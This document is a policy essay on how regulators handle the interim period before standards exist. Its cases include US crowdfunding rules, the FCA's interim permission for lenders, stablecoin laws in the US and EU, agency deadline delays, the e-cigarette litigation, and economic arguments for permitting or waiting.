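Start-ups could still raise money through crowdfunding if they offered something other than shares. In 2012 Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, raised $2.4 million on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter from about 9,500 people, most of whom were ordering early versions of the product. Facebook agreed to buy the company for $2 billion in March 2014. The backers got none of that money because the law had not let Oculus sell them shares this way. Oculus is an extreme example, and most start-ups fail, but supporters of the JOBS Act had this kind of opportunity in mind.

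Richer people had to wait less, because from September 2013 companies could advertise share sales to the general public as long as every buyer was an accredited investor. For most individuals, that means having an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. The JOBS Act had required the SEC to write this rule too, and it took effect more than two and a half years before the crowdfunding rules.

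States wrote their own crowdfunding exemptions. Kansas and Georgia did so in 2011, before Congress had acted, and about 30 states had one by the time the SEC finished its rules. The state exemptions relied on an old federal exemption for sales made entirely within one state, so a company had to do most of its business in its home state and screen out website visitors from other states. Companies had filed only about a hundred of these offerings by late 2015, which gave the SEC very little experience to learn from.

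### How large the crowdfunding market became

The national market that followed was small. Huang and Ivanov (2025), in *Analysis of Crowdfunding Under the JOBS Act*, counted 8,492 offerings by 7,134 companies from May 2016 to the end of 2024. The offerings' minimum targets totaled about $560 million, an average of $66,000 per offering. Almost all the companies said they would accept more than the minimum, so the targets understate what they hoped to raise.

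Companies raised $54 million through crowdfunding in the year to June 2019, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Small Business Advocate Releases First Annual Report* (2020). They raised $1.4 trillion, about 26,000 times as much, under Rule 506(b), the usual exemption for private share sales.

The four-year wait can explain only part of this. Congress had capped the amount a company could raise so low that one with better options would rarely bother with the paperwork. The SEC raised the annual limit to $5 million in 2021. Crowdfunding also tends to attract companies that professional investors have turned down.

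The SEC has brought few fraud cases over offerings made under these rules. Its first enforcement action came in September 2021, five years after the rules took effect, and concerned about $2 million raised for cannabis property ventures. That suggests the investment caps and disclosure rules helped limit fraud. But the market's small size also made it a poor target for a fraud like Ezubao, which took in more than ten times as much money in about 18 months as the combined minimum targets of American companies' offerings over eight years.

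### Interim permission for British lenders

Britain had a different problem when it tightened the regulation of consumer credit. Tens of thousands of firms already held licenses from the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), whose checks were light. On April 1, 2014, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which also regulates investment firms and the conduct of banks, took over. It could not review every firm by that date, and closing them all would have cut off credit to the public. It gave them interim permission instead. The process worked like this:

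1. A firm with an OFT license registered with the FCA before the changeover and could then keep trading without a review.
2. The FCA's rules on how to treat customers applied from the first day, with a few months' grace for some of them.
3. The FCA assigned each firm one of 17 application periods, the last of which closed on March 31, 2016, according to the FCA (2015). It gave early periods to the firms it considered riskiest, including debt managers and payday lenders.
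4. A firm that did not apply in its period lost its permission. One that did apply could trade until the FCA decided.

About 50,000 firms moved to FCA regulation with interim permission, according to *1,400 firms ousted by FCA*, an article in the mortgage trade magazine MPA. By the end of 2015, application periods had closed for 40,603 firms, and only 22,370 of them had applied, according to the FCA's *Consumer Credit Authorisations* (2016). The other 45 percent, more than 18,000 firms, gave up their permission, so most of the firms that left did so without any review. The FCA had refused 40 firms, and another 1,408 had withdrawn their applications, some presumably because they expected a refusal.

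Many of the firms that left were probably harmless, such as shops that had stopped arranging credit for customers. That so many left at the first request for paperwork also suggests that the old register gave little information about who was actually lending.

The FCA processed applications fairly quickly. In late 2015 it took an average of eight weeks for low-risk firms and 27 weeks for those needing full permission. By March 31, 2016, only 3,544 firms still had interim permission, according to FCA figures. A few difficult cases took much longer, and P2P lending platforms were among those still waiting in 2017, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA still considering “complex” P2P cases for authorisation* (2017). In 2014 the government had estimated the one-off net cost of the whole exercise at £65 million to £111 million.

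### What happened to payday lenders

Payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans lasting a few weeks, were the main target. 5SAH (2015), a London barristers' chambers, reported that the number of these lenders had shrunk by a third and that 153 firms had decided not to reapply. The Independent's *Tougher rules turn half of Britain’s 210 payday lenders away* reported a larger decline. According to MPA, firms made 6.3 million payday loans in the first half of 2013 and 1.8 million in a comparable period about two years later. The charity Citizens Advice handled 45 percent fewer payday loan problems in the first three months of 2015 than a year earlier.

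Interim permission alone did not cause this decline. In July 2014 the FCA restricted how often a lender could extend a loan and how often it could try to take repayments from a borrower's bank account. In January 2015 it capped interest and charges at 0.8 percent a day, and at the amount of the original loan in total. The cap probably did more to shrink lending than the prospect of a review. Interim permission mattered because it put every lender on a list, made it subject to the FCA's rules, and set a date by which it had to show that it qualified for full permission.

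The FCA could also withdraw an interim permission, as it did with the payday lender WPPL. According to the FCA, WPPL's sole director, Andrew Hart, had given a court evidence he knew to be false. The FCA also banned him and rejected the firm's application.

The lenders' trade body, the Consumer Finance Association, warned that illegal loan sharks would replace the firms that left. In 2017, an FCA review found no evidence that borrowers whom payday lenders had turned away were going to loan sharks in significant numbers. But this is hard to measure, because few people will report an illegal loan in a survey.

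Platforms could also fail after a full review. Lendy, a peer-to-peer platform for property loans, traded for years under interim permission and received full authorization in July 2018. It collapsed ten months later, owing investors more than £150 million.

### Buy-now-pay-later credit

Britain has since reused the method for buy-now-pay-later credit, the interest-free installments that many online shops offer. Older law exempted this lending from regulation, and it grew quickly during the pandemic. In February 2021, a review for the FCA's board called for urgent regulation. Parliament approved the legislation only in July 2025, with a start date of July 15, 2026.

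Under the scheme, lenders already in the market could register with the FCA before the start date and continue under temporary permission. They then had six months from that date to apply for full authorization. As in 2014, the FCA's rules, including checks on whether a customer can afford to repay, were due to apply to them from the first day. This method shortens the last step of an interim period, but it could not shorten the five years in which ministers consulted and postponed.

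### The clock in the US stablecoin law

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers of the largest stablecoins hold cash and government debt so they can repay holders on request. Until 2025 the United States had no federal law written for stablecoins, and issuers operated under state licenses or from abroad.

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act on July 18, 2025. It requires stablecoin issuers to hold at least one dollar of safe assets for every dollar of tokens, publish their holdings monthly and redeem tokens promptly. Once the Act takes effect, only approved issuers may issue payment stablecoins in the United States.

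According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *GENIUS Act Enacted* (2025), the law takes effect on January 18, 2027, or 120 days after the federal banking regulators issue final rules, whichever comes first. The fixed date ensures that the law takes effect even if the rules are late. The 120-day provision would have rewarded agencies and companies for finishing early, because new issuers could have entered the market sooner.

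Congress told the regulators to finish the rules within one year of enactment. If they had, the Act would have taken effect in mid-November 2026. None of the main rules was final by the July 18 deadline, according to The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules*. Any rule issued after September 20 was too late to bring the start forward, so the backstop date applied.

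The agencies stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Agency | Issuers it covers | State of its main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | National banks' subsidiaries and federally licensed nonbanks | Proposed February 2026, final October 2026 |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Subsidiaries of many state-chartered banks | Proposed; final rule planned by the end of 2026 |
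| Federal Reserve | Subsidiaries of state-chartered banks that are its members | Proposed September 24, 2026 |
| National Credit Union Administration | Subsidiaries of credit unions | Proposed |
| Treasury | Money laundering, sanctions and the test for state regimes | Proposed |

The OCC was the first to propose rules, in *GENIUS Act Regulations* (2026), and its final rule appears to be the only main rule that is finished. It takes effect on the same day as the Act. It does not cover money laundering or sanctions, which the OCC left for a separate rulemaking with the Treasury, according to *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026). In September, FDIC chairman Travis Hill gave the year-end target for his agency's stablecoin rulemaking, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Hill: FDIC on track to issue stablecoin rulemaking by year's end* (2026). The Federal Reserve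 was the last to propose rules, as Campbell's *Fed proposes stablecoin rules under GENIUS Act* (2026) reported, and left itself less than four months to collect comments and finish.

*A Look Back at One Year of GENIUS Implementation*, from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, criticizes the federal agencies for moving at different speeds despite a duty to coordinate. It also faults the OCC's proposal on capital and consumer protection. State supervisors are not neutral, since they compete with the OCC to license stablecoin issuers, but the dates show that the agencies did move at different speeds.

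The OCC changed its proposed rule in response to comments. The GENIUS Act forbids issuers to pay interest to people who hold their tokens. Under the proposal, the OCC would have presumed that an issuer was evading this ban if it had certain arrangements with a partner that paid holders, unless the issuer could show otherwise. The final rule drops this presumption, according to WilmerHale's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule for Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Banks had wanted a strict ban because they fear losing deposits to stablecoins.

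Law360 warned that each day of delay left companies less time to prepare for the fixed start date, and raised the question of whether Congress would still want the Act to start in January 2027. Even companies under the OCC got less than three months with the final text, and in October the agency had not yet announced when it would begin accepting applications.

Regulators may waive requirements for up to 12 months for a company whose application is pending when the Act takes effect. Exchanges and other service providers may also keep offering tokens from unapproved issuers until July 18, 2028, according to Paul, Weiss.

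### The EU's transition for crypto firms

The EU adopted its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in May 2023, two years before the American law. Its rules for stablecoin issuers applied from June 30, 2024, and those for exchanges, brokers and other service providers from December 30, 2024.

Service providers that were operating lawfully before December 30, 2024 could continue under their old national rules, without a MiCA license, until July 1, 2026, or until an authority decided on their application. Each member state could shorten this 18-month period or refuse it. The Netherlands allowed six months, Germany 12 and France the full 18.

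Issuers of tokens tied to a single currency got no such transition. Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, did not seek authorization, and in January 2025 the EU's securities regulator told exchanges to stop offering unauthorized stablecoins by the end of March. Tether's American rival Circle had obtained a French license on the first business day after the rules began to apply. Applying the rules without a transition worked here partly because holders had an obvious substitute in Circle's stablecoin.

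The detailed standards were late in Europe as well. In March 2025, three months after firms needed to be able to apply, the EU published its standard for what a service provider's application must contain. The transition period gave firms a basis for operating during that gap. It also created pressure at the end, because a license from one member state is valid in all of them, so firms could apply where they expected the quickest answer. In July 2025 the EU's securities regulator published a review of how Malta had authorized one crypto firm, which found that the Maltese authority should have examined some risks more thoroughly.

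Unlike the EU's deadline for medical devices, MiCA's date held. There were far fewer crypto firms than devices, and nobody's treatment depended on them.

### Why financial losses differ from other harms

The best argument for letting financial products onto the market before the rules are complete is that people who lose money can in principle get it back, whereas no court could undo Elaine Herzberg's death or a patient's injury from metal particles in the hip. This argument depends on somebody still having the money.

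Compensation usually comes from the firm, and only while it is solvent. In October 2014 the FCA got Wonga, then Britain's biggest payday lender, to write off £220 million owed by 330,000 customers who should never have received their loans. Wonga collapsed in August 2018 after a surge of complaints about older loans, and former customers with valid claims received 4.3 pence for each pound they were due. Chinese savers had a similar experience on a far larger scale.

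Many financial standards therefore exist to make sure customers can get their money back. If a platform keeps savers' cash in a separate bank account, or an issuer holds a dollar of Treasury bills for each token, it can fail without its customers losing their money. Regulators can write requirements like these early because doing so takes little understanding of the new technology. China's rule on keeping customers' money with a bank had little to do with the internet and could have been in force years before Ezubao opened.

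Runs are the other difference, and they leave regulators very little time. TerraUSD, a stablecoin that had no dollars behind it and relied on trading with a sister token, lost nearly all its value within about a week in May 2022. The two tokens had together been worth more than $40 billion. In March 2023 Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of its stablecoin's reserves were stuck in the failed Silicon Valley Bank. The token fell to about 87 cents over a weekend and recovered only after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

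An agency that learns of harm from complaints, as the FDA did with surgical mesh, has months or years to react before most of the damage is done. In a run, however, the people who withdraw first are paid in full and the rest bear the loss, so each new warning gives the others more reason to withdraw. Savers withdrew from sound Chinese platforms in 2018 for the same reason.

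## Why do standards arrive late, and what ends the wait?

In four of the cases told so far, an agency missed a date that Congress had set.

| Task | Congress's deadline | Finished | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule for small commercial drones | August 2014 | June 2016 | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
| Crowdfunding rules | December 2012 | October 2015 | 9 months | 3.6 years |
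| Decisions on the old high-risk device types | December 1995 | December 2019 | 5 years | 29 years |
| Drone flights beyond the pilot's sight: proposal | September 2024 | August 2025 | 4 months | 15 months |
| Drone flights beyond the pilot's sight: final rule | December 7, 2026 | Not finished; in White House review since July 2026 | 16 months from the proposal | Still running |

The agencies took roughly two to six times as long as Congress allowed. Congress gave the SEC nine months and the FAA two and a half years, but both needed about four years, so the deadlines were a poor guide to the amount of work. The four-month deadline for the proposal on flights beyond the pilot's sight was never realistic, since White House review alone can take three months.

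Agencies faced no consequences for being late. The FAA even gained time by proposing its rule late, because the deadline for the final rule ran from the date of the proposal. President Trump had set an earlier deadline of February 1, 2026 in an executive order, but the FAA missed it, according to DroneXL (2026).

People who study late standards usually blame a lack of expertise, slow procedure, the difficulty of measuring safety, or firms that profit from waiting. Each explanation fits some cases better than others.

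### Agencies without enough experts

The FDA's medical device bureau was about two years old when Congress passed the 1976 law, which covered everything from tongue depressors to pacemakers. The FAA was better placed to regulate drones because it had certified aircraft for decades, but its inspectors still had almost no training on drones in 2016, two years after the first exemptions. According to the timeline in the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026), the agency created an Emerging Technologies Division in the inspectors' branch in the early 2020s.

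The best staffing figures are for NHTSA, which had about 800 employees at the start of 2025, after growing by 30 percent under President Biden, according to Just Auto. That February, a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is regulated by the agency, began eliminating jobs there. Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* reported 70 to 80 departures, including half of the small team that oversaw self-driving cars. NHTSA called the number "modest," Fortune (2025) reported.

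NHTSA's staff losses grew. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk* that the agency had lost 25 percent of its employees and that its automated driving office had at one point been down to four people. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who testified at the same hearing, said the office could fit in a McDonald's. Cantwell opposes the administration, but her 25 percent figure is plausible because it would put NHTSA at about 600 people, roughly its size before the Biden-era growth.

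A lack of experts does not explain the delays in the table very well, although an office of four can hardly design a driving test. The SEC had regulated share sales for almost 80 years when Congress asked it for crowdfunding rules, and it still took almost five times as long as Congress allowed. The FDA sorted its remaining high-risk devices by priority in 1994, then took another 25 years to finish. Expertise probably affects what an agency can write more than when it finishes.

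### Where agencies get their knowledge

An agency that lacks experts has to rely on outside ones, as the FDA did when it used panels of doctors and engineers to classify devices. The 1976 law gave industry and consumers each a nonvoting seat on every panel. The specialists who knew a device best had often worked for its maker, so the FDA had to choose between expertise and independence. Since 1997 it has also been able to recognize standards written by private bodies, and manufacturers' engineers do much of the work on those bodies' committees. Outside advice was not always lenient, though. The panel that reviewed metal-on-metal hips in 2001 wanted to keep them in the strictest class, but the FDA left them on sale for another 15 years.

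The FAA used committees and pilot programs. In 2022, a committee with many members from the drone industry recommended giving drones priority over some crewed aircraft, and groups representing pilots dissented. The FAA included a version of that idea in its 2025 proposal, and DroneXL blames that provision for the delay since. The committee saved the FAA some work at the start, but those it had outvoted objected again during the public comments.

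The operators who supply data to the pilot programs also want the rule, which is hard to avoid because nobody else has drones flying long distances. According to Daleo, the second phase of the FAA's BEYOND program will cover flights around airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

NHTSA has borrowed from the carmakers themselves, and its reasons had as much to do with judges as with knowledge.

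### Procedure and lawsuits

Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), describe how NHTSA gave up writing ambitious rules. Congress created the agency in 1966 expecting it to write rules that would force carmakers to develop safer cars, and added the power to order recalls almost as an afterthought.

Carmakers could challenge a rule in court as soon as NHTSA issued it, before anyone had tried to comply. Between 1968 and 1978 the agency lost six of ten such cases. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, and there could hardly be any for a technology that carmakers had not yet adopted. NHTSA lost on its two most ambitious rules, on airbags and other automatic protection in 1972 and on antilock brakes for trucks in 1978.

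Over roughly the same years, NHTSA won its main recall cases. Judges accepted that the agency only had to show more than a trivial number of failures in a part that mattered for safety, without explaining the failures or pointing to any injury. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980. By the agency's own account, no major new standard took effect from 1974 to 1986.

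Recalls were a poor substitute for standards because few crashes came from faulty vehicles. A federal study in 2008 attributed 2.4 percent of crashes to vehicle failure and about 95 percent to drivers or road conditions. A standard can help a driver avoid a mistake or survive one, while a recall for a bad part does neither. In a driverless car, the driver's mistakes become defects in the product, so recalls are a better tool for these cars than they were for conventional ones.

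Congress tried setting deadlines, passing eight laws between 1991 and 2012 that ordered NHTSA to work on particular safety rules, usually on a tight timetable. It did not change the legal tests that the agency kept failing in court and did little to expand the agency's capacity. NHTSA opposed many of these orders, telling Congress that it could not follow the required procedure in the time given, that it needed longer to develop crash-test dummies, and that hasty rules would end in litigation. Under a 2005 law, it could extend most of the deadlines without limit if it notified the congressional committees and set new dates.

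NHTSA found a legally safer way to write rules by requiring what carmakers were already doing or what other countries already demanded. Congress did the same when it ordered carmakers to fit a device that keeps a car in park until the driver presses the brake, which four out of five new cars already had. Industry rarely sues over such rules, but this approach also lets it set the priorities and pace of regulation. Mashaw and Harfst think the long delay over airbags may have led to deaths.

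Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed their account before a Senate committee in 2013, saying that the supposed slowdown in rulemaking and surge in recalls do not hold up against the evidence. Statistical studies of many agencies have also found less of a slowdown than the theory predicts. Mashaw and Harfst answer that such comparisons lack good data and a clear baseline. A simple count of rules would also give equal weight to a rule that makes carmakers develop the airbag and one that moves a serial number to the outside of a tire, both of which NHTSA has worked on.

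Procedure also explains part of the device delay, since the FDA finished the clean-up after Congress allowed it a simpler kind of order in 2012. But the FDA had started the clean-up in 2009, so the simpler procedure doesn't fully explain why the delay ended.

One proposed way to shorten the wait is negotiated rulemaking, in which the agency and the affected parties write the proposal together before publishing it. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Negotiated Rulemaking* gives an example that took nine months from proposal to final rule, compared with just over three years for an ordinary NHTSA rule on stability control in heavy vehicles. The comparison makes negotiation look faster than it is, because the nine months exclude the bargaining that came before the proposal.

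### No agreed way to measure safety

The lawsuits over NHTSA's standards were partly about measurement. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the antilock brake case, the court noted that the law requires every standard to be stated in objective terms. This means a manufacturer must be able to run the agency's test and get the same result. The 1972 airbag decision depended on whether NHTSA's crash test met that requirement.

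A standard for braking distance is easy to write, but one for driving is very hard, as NHTSA said in 2020 when it declined to require safety assessments. This difficulty is the best explanation for the missing driving standard, for which Congress never set a date. European committees writing AI standards have a similar problem, and their standards are also late.

It explains much less of the table. The SEC did not have to measure anything new to decide who may invest how much. For small drones, the FAA got around the problem by restricting where they fly. A dispute over who must give way seems to have held up the rule for longer flights. Testing can't settle that dispute because it is about who bears a risk.

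### Firms that gain from waiting

A firm that already sells a product loses nothing while a rule is pending, and the rule may cost it a great deal. Mashaw and Harfst repeat a car executive's reported explanation that the industry fought even minor proposals so that NHTSA would "never get to the big ones." Makers of old high-risk devices had the money and lawyers to press the FDA to move faster, but they also benefited from delay, because their products were already on sale and premarket approval was expensive. Very few patients knew that the agency was years behind.

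Firms that a ban keeps out have the opposite interest. Drone companies and their trade association pressed the FAA constantly, and start-ups pressed the SEC. The rules still came late, but by a few years rather than decades. With so few cases, that difference could have other causes.

When one industry presses for a rule, another can also resist it. AIN (2026) reported that the proposed rule for longer flights covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds, 24 times the limit for small drones. Pilots who might have to give way to these drones have good reason to dispute the details.

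### A deadline that an agency met

The first federal car standards arrived on time. President Johnson signed the vehicle safety law on September 9, 1966, and put William Haddon, a public-health doctor, in charge of a new agency (Weingroff, 2021, *A Moment in Time*). The agency asked for suggestions on October 8 and issued the standards on January 31, 1967, the last day allowed and 144 days after the signing. They applied to 1968 models.

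He could do this because Congress had required the agency to base its initial standards on existing ones as far as possible, a requirement that Carter, a later NHTSA official, explained in a 1972 letter. The federal government already had specifications for the cars it bought. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) traces them to congressional hearings that began in 1956. Industry engineering practices supplied much of the rest. The quickly issued standards therefore drew on about ten years of earlier work.

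Carmakers had done some of that work, including all the research behind the standard for steering columns that protect the driver's chest in a crash, which they considered a good standard. When Congress passed the law, a trade paper complained in a headline that it "strips auto industry of freedom." But the carmakers kept quiet when the 95 pages of standards came out, and felt "a private sense of relief," Time reported.

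Many car safety standards were still missing in the late 1960s. *Safety in Motoring* (The Press, 1967) reported that by October 1967 the U.S. government had another 47 proposals waiting, with 18 planned for January 1969 and the rest for later. In the spring of 1968, according to Commercial Motor, officials were still only considering requirements for how well tires grip a wet road and for guards that stop a car from sliding under the back of a truck. The standard for those guards on new trailers took effect in 1998. The first rule on protecting people inside the car dealt with seat belts, according to a history from IIHS, the insurers' road safety institute. Congress ordered airbags in 1991.

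Borrowed standards also become outdated. An early tire standard went more than 30 years without an upgrade while radial tires replaced the older design it was written for. NHTSA eventually stopped enforcing the standard.

The early standards did some good. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* cites an NHTSA estimate that federal standards saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. That period begins before the standards did, so the total probably includes lives saved by equipment that carmakers fitted by choice. Mashaw and Harfst add that, according to the agency's own research, much of the fall in death rates would have happened without the standards.

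Haddon's method works only if somebody has already written usable specifications. The government had bought cars for decades before 1966 and had purchasing specifications for them, but no comparable specification exists for driving software.

### E-cigarettes and the court

In June 2009 Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco. To sell a product that was not on the market by February 2007, a company would need the agency's authorization, which required showing that selling the product was appropriate for protecting public health. The law covered cigarettes immediately and let the FDA add other products by rule. The FDA proposed adding e-cigarettes in April 2014 and, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, issued the final rule in May 2016. The rule took effect that August. Companies had sold e-cigarettes without any federal review for the seven years since the law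 passed.

After that, almost every e-cigarette on the market lacked an authorization it legally needed. The FDA used enforcement discretion and gave makers of existing products two years to apply. In May 2017 it extended the deadline by three months. That August it moved the deadline to 2022 and let products stay on sale for as long as the review took.

The federal government's yearly school survey shows how many teenagers were vaping in the meantime:

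| Year | High-school students who had vaped in the past 30 days | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | FDA says it will write a rule |
| 2014 | 13.4% | Rule proposed |
| 2016 | 11.3% | Rule takes effect, applications due in 2018 |
| 2017 | 11.7% | Applications postponed to 2022 |
| 2018 | 20.8% | Health groups sue |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Court sets a date in 2020 |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Applications arrive in September |

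The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued the FDA in March 2018. Courts normally let an agency decide whom to pursue and when, but the FDA had given a whole industry a postponement. In May 2019 Judge Paul Grimm held that the FDA had exceeded its authority and that its delay had contributed to the rise in youth vaping, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *American Academy of Pediatrics, et al. v. Food and Drug Administration*.

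The government then argued that the court could not order the FDA to take particular steps. If the judge insisted on a date, the government wanted at least ten months for applications and a year for review, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Grimm adopted this fallback schedule in July, giving companies ten months, until May 12, 2020, to apply, as the American Lung Association's *In Public Health Win, Federal Court Sets 10-Month Deadline for E-Cigarette Makers* (2019) reported. He had little sympathy for firms that said they needed longer. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network quoted his finding of "a purposeful avoidance by the industry" of the requirements.

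An appeals court dismissed the challenges to Judge Grimm's decisions in May 2020, according to CStore Decisions (2020). The pandemic delayed the application deadline to September 9, 2020, and companies applied for more than six million products. The FDA rejected most of them and authorized its first e-cigarette in October 2021. Reviews of some big brands ran far past the one-year review period, and Juul wasn't authorized until July 2025.

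The order ended the postponement, but it seems to have contributed less to the drop in vaping than the dates suggest. Students answered the 2020 survey months before any application was due. By then Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21, the FDA had begun to act against flavored cartridges, and an outbreak of vaping-related lung injuries had frightened people. The judge's point about the harm from delay is also open to doubt. Under the original schedule, companies would have applied in August 2018 and kept selling during the review, and the jump to 20.8 percent had already appeared in that spring's survey. A company expecting a review in 2018 might have advertised more carefully, but the seven years it took to write the rule probably did more damage than the postponement.

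### When a court will force a late rule

Grimm's case was easier than most because the FDA had suspended a duty that Congress placed on companies. Making an agency finish a rule it hasn't written is harder. US law lets a court "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed." To decide what is unreasonable, most courts use factors from a 1984 telephone case, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, which lawyers call the TRAC factors:

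- whether the time taken follows some rule of reason
- whether Congress set a timetable
- whether lives and health are at stake, or only money
- what other work the agency would have to put off
- who is harmed by the delay, and how badly

The agency does not have to have acted in bad faith.

A missed deadline greatly helps a lawsuit over agency delay, but courts disagree about how much. Some hold that a judge must order an agency to act once it misses a date set by Congress. Others treat the date as one factor among several, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay*. Either way, a court can set a date for the rule but cannot dictate what it contains. Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the factors malleable and increasingly ineffective, and want judges to take a more structured look at the deadline and how the agency actually works.

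Even after a court rules that an agency has delayed too long, the new standard can take years. Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked OSHA in 1993 to tighten its limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. A federal appeals court found the delay unreasonable in December 2002, and OSHA published the new limit in February 2006.

None of the late rules in the table came out under a court order. The main harm drone companies and crowdfunding websites could claim was lost money, which counts for less than harm to health under the TRAC factors, and the same agency would still regulate them after a lawsuit. Patients with old device types had a stronger claim, but most did not know they had one.

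The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) explains that Congress can also press an agency through hearings and its control of the budget. The strongest tool is a hammer, a provision that imposes a drastic consequence if the agency misses its deadline. In 1984 Congress passed a ban on burying untreated hazardous waste, to take effect in stages unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written treatment standards by each stage's deadline. Companies that depended on landfills then needed the standards as much as environmentalists did. The agency issued the last of the standards on May 8, 1990, the day the final stage of the ban was due.

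## Is it better to permit or to forbid while standards are pending?

The Environmental Protection Agency finished its hazardous-waste standards on the day the last stage of the landfill ban was due, which is a good argument for forbidding an activity until its standards exist. But a ban also deprives the public of any good the technology would have done in the meantime. Permission is probably the better default when harms are small, visible and possible to compensate, provided that something forces the interim period to end. Prohibition makes more sense when a single accident could do more harm than years of use would do good. People who disagree about the default often disagree mainly about which description fits the technology.

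### Learning by using the technology

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), a book from the free-market Mercatus Center, Adam Thierer describes the choice as "the permission question" of whether inventors must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy something new. He thinks the default should be "innovation allowed" unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it.

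Thierer's argument is mostly about knowledge. "Wisdom is born of experience, including experiences that involve risk," he writes. Users discover benefits and hazards that no official could have predicted, and they adapt. Regulators who act on worst-case scenarios never find out whether they were right. His main example is the internet. A 1982 MIT handbook warned students that it was illegal to use ARPAnet, the internet's predecessor, for anything that did not directly support government business. Commercial use remained off limits until 1989. Nobody could have measured the loss at the time, because online shops and search engines did not exist yet.

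The best argument for permitting is that the harm done by forbidding a product is harder to see. A patient with a faulty hip implant knows who made it, but people who would have benefited from a forbidden product usually don't know what they missed.

The internet is a favorable example, though, because a bad website in 1995 could do little damage and its owner could take it down. Thierer also wants "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothetical, harm" before officials restrict a technology. In Tempe that evidence was Elaine Herzberg's death. With surgical mesh, the evidence took years to build up because nobody kept a register of operations, and society can't learn from a technology's use unless somebody collects the results.

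### What Peltzman found about new drugs

The best-known figures in favor of permitting come from a change to the default in American drug law. Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug as unsafe. That year, Congress responded to thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. It required companies to wait for the FDA to find a drug both safe and effective before selling it, and it removed the agency's time limit.

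Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) counted an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. New chemical entities are drugs with an active ingredient not sold before. To estimate how many would have appeared without the 1962 drug law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before it, using the size of the drug market and spending on doctors. The model predicted about 41 a year for the 1960s, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

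Peltzman then used the prices and market shares of new drugs to estimate how much patients had lost, and subtracted the money the law saved by keeping useless drugs off the market. The net loss was $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. He estimated that the savings were tiny because demand for the drugs of 1960–62 barely fell in their first four years. He reasoned that it would have fallen more if doctors had found many of them useless.

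His results had an "exceedingly chilly reception" among policy specialists, according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment in the same journal, and the argument has several weak points:

- Steady sales show that a drug works only if doctors can tell. Many patients recover without treatment, and one doctor sees too few cases to notice a modest effect. That is why researchers run controlled trials.
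- Some of Peltzman's own evidence points the other way. By his deliberately harsh reading of the American Medical Association's ratings, 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 had no proven effect, against 2 of 94 from 1964–70. He thought the difference could too easily be chance.
- American introductions fell by 54 percent relative to Britain's, but by 66 percent relative to his forecast for the same period. Some of the drop may therefore have had causes that both countries shared. Peltzman's answer was that British firms also sold in America, so the American law discouraged them too.
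- The article leaves out safety. Peltzman's larger study did weigh the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine.

Even so, if the law caused only half of the drop, Americans got about 12 fewer new drugs a year. A ban without standards could do even more harm, because a drug company in 1965 could at least run the trials the FDA wanted, whereas a drone company in 2012 had no test to pass. But the 180-day window under the old law had been enough for the FDA to keep thalidomide, the drug that led Congress to change the law, off the American market.

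### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives a more formal reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore afterward. If people will later learn how valuable the wilderness is, that counts against developing it now, even if they don't mind taking risks. They describe the effect as "a reduction in net benefits from development," and economists now call it quasi-option value.

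Suppose a project is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 80, and nobody can undo it. Starting now is worth 10 on average. If a year's delay costs 5 and reveals which outcome is coming, waiting is worth 45, because the builder goes ahead only in the good case. If the year reveals nothing, waiting is worth only 5, so starting now is better. The OECD states in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that delay has this extra value only where there is a chance to learn more.

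The value of a ban depends on whether people can learn about the danger without public use. During the FAA's nine years of restrictions, for example, engineers could have tested on the ground what a small drone does to a jet engine. But it is hard to learn how a driverless car handles an unusual street closure without putting it on public streets. The risk of irreversible harm can be a reason to permit a technology as well as a reason to wait, since a patient may die because a drug was delayed.

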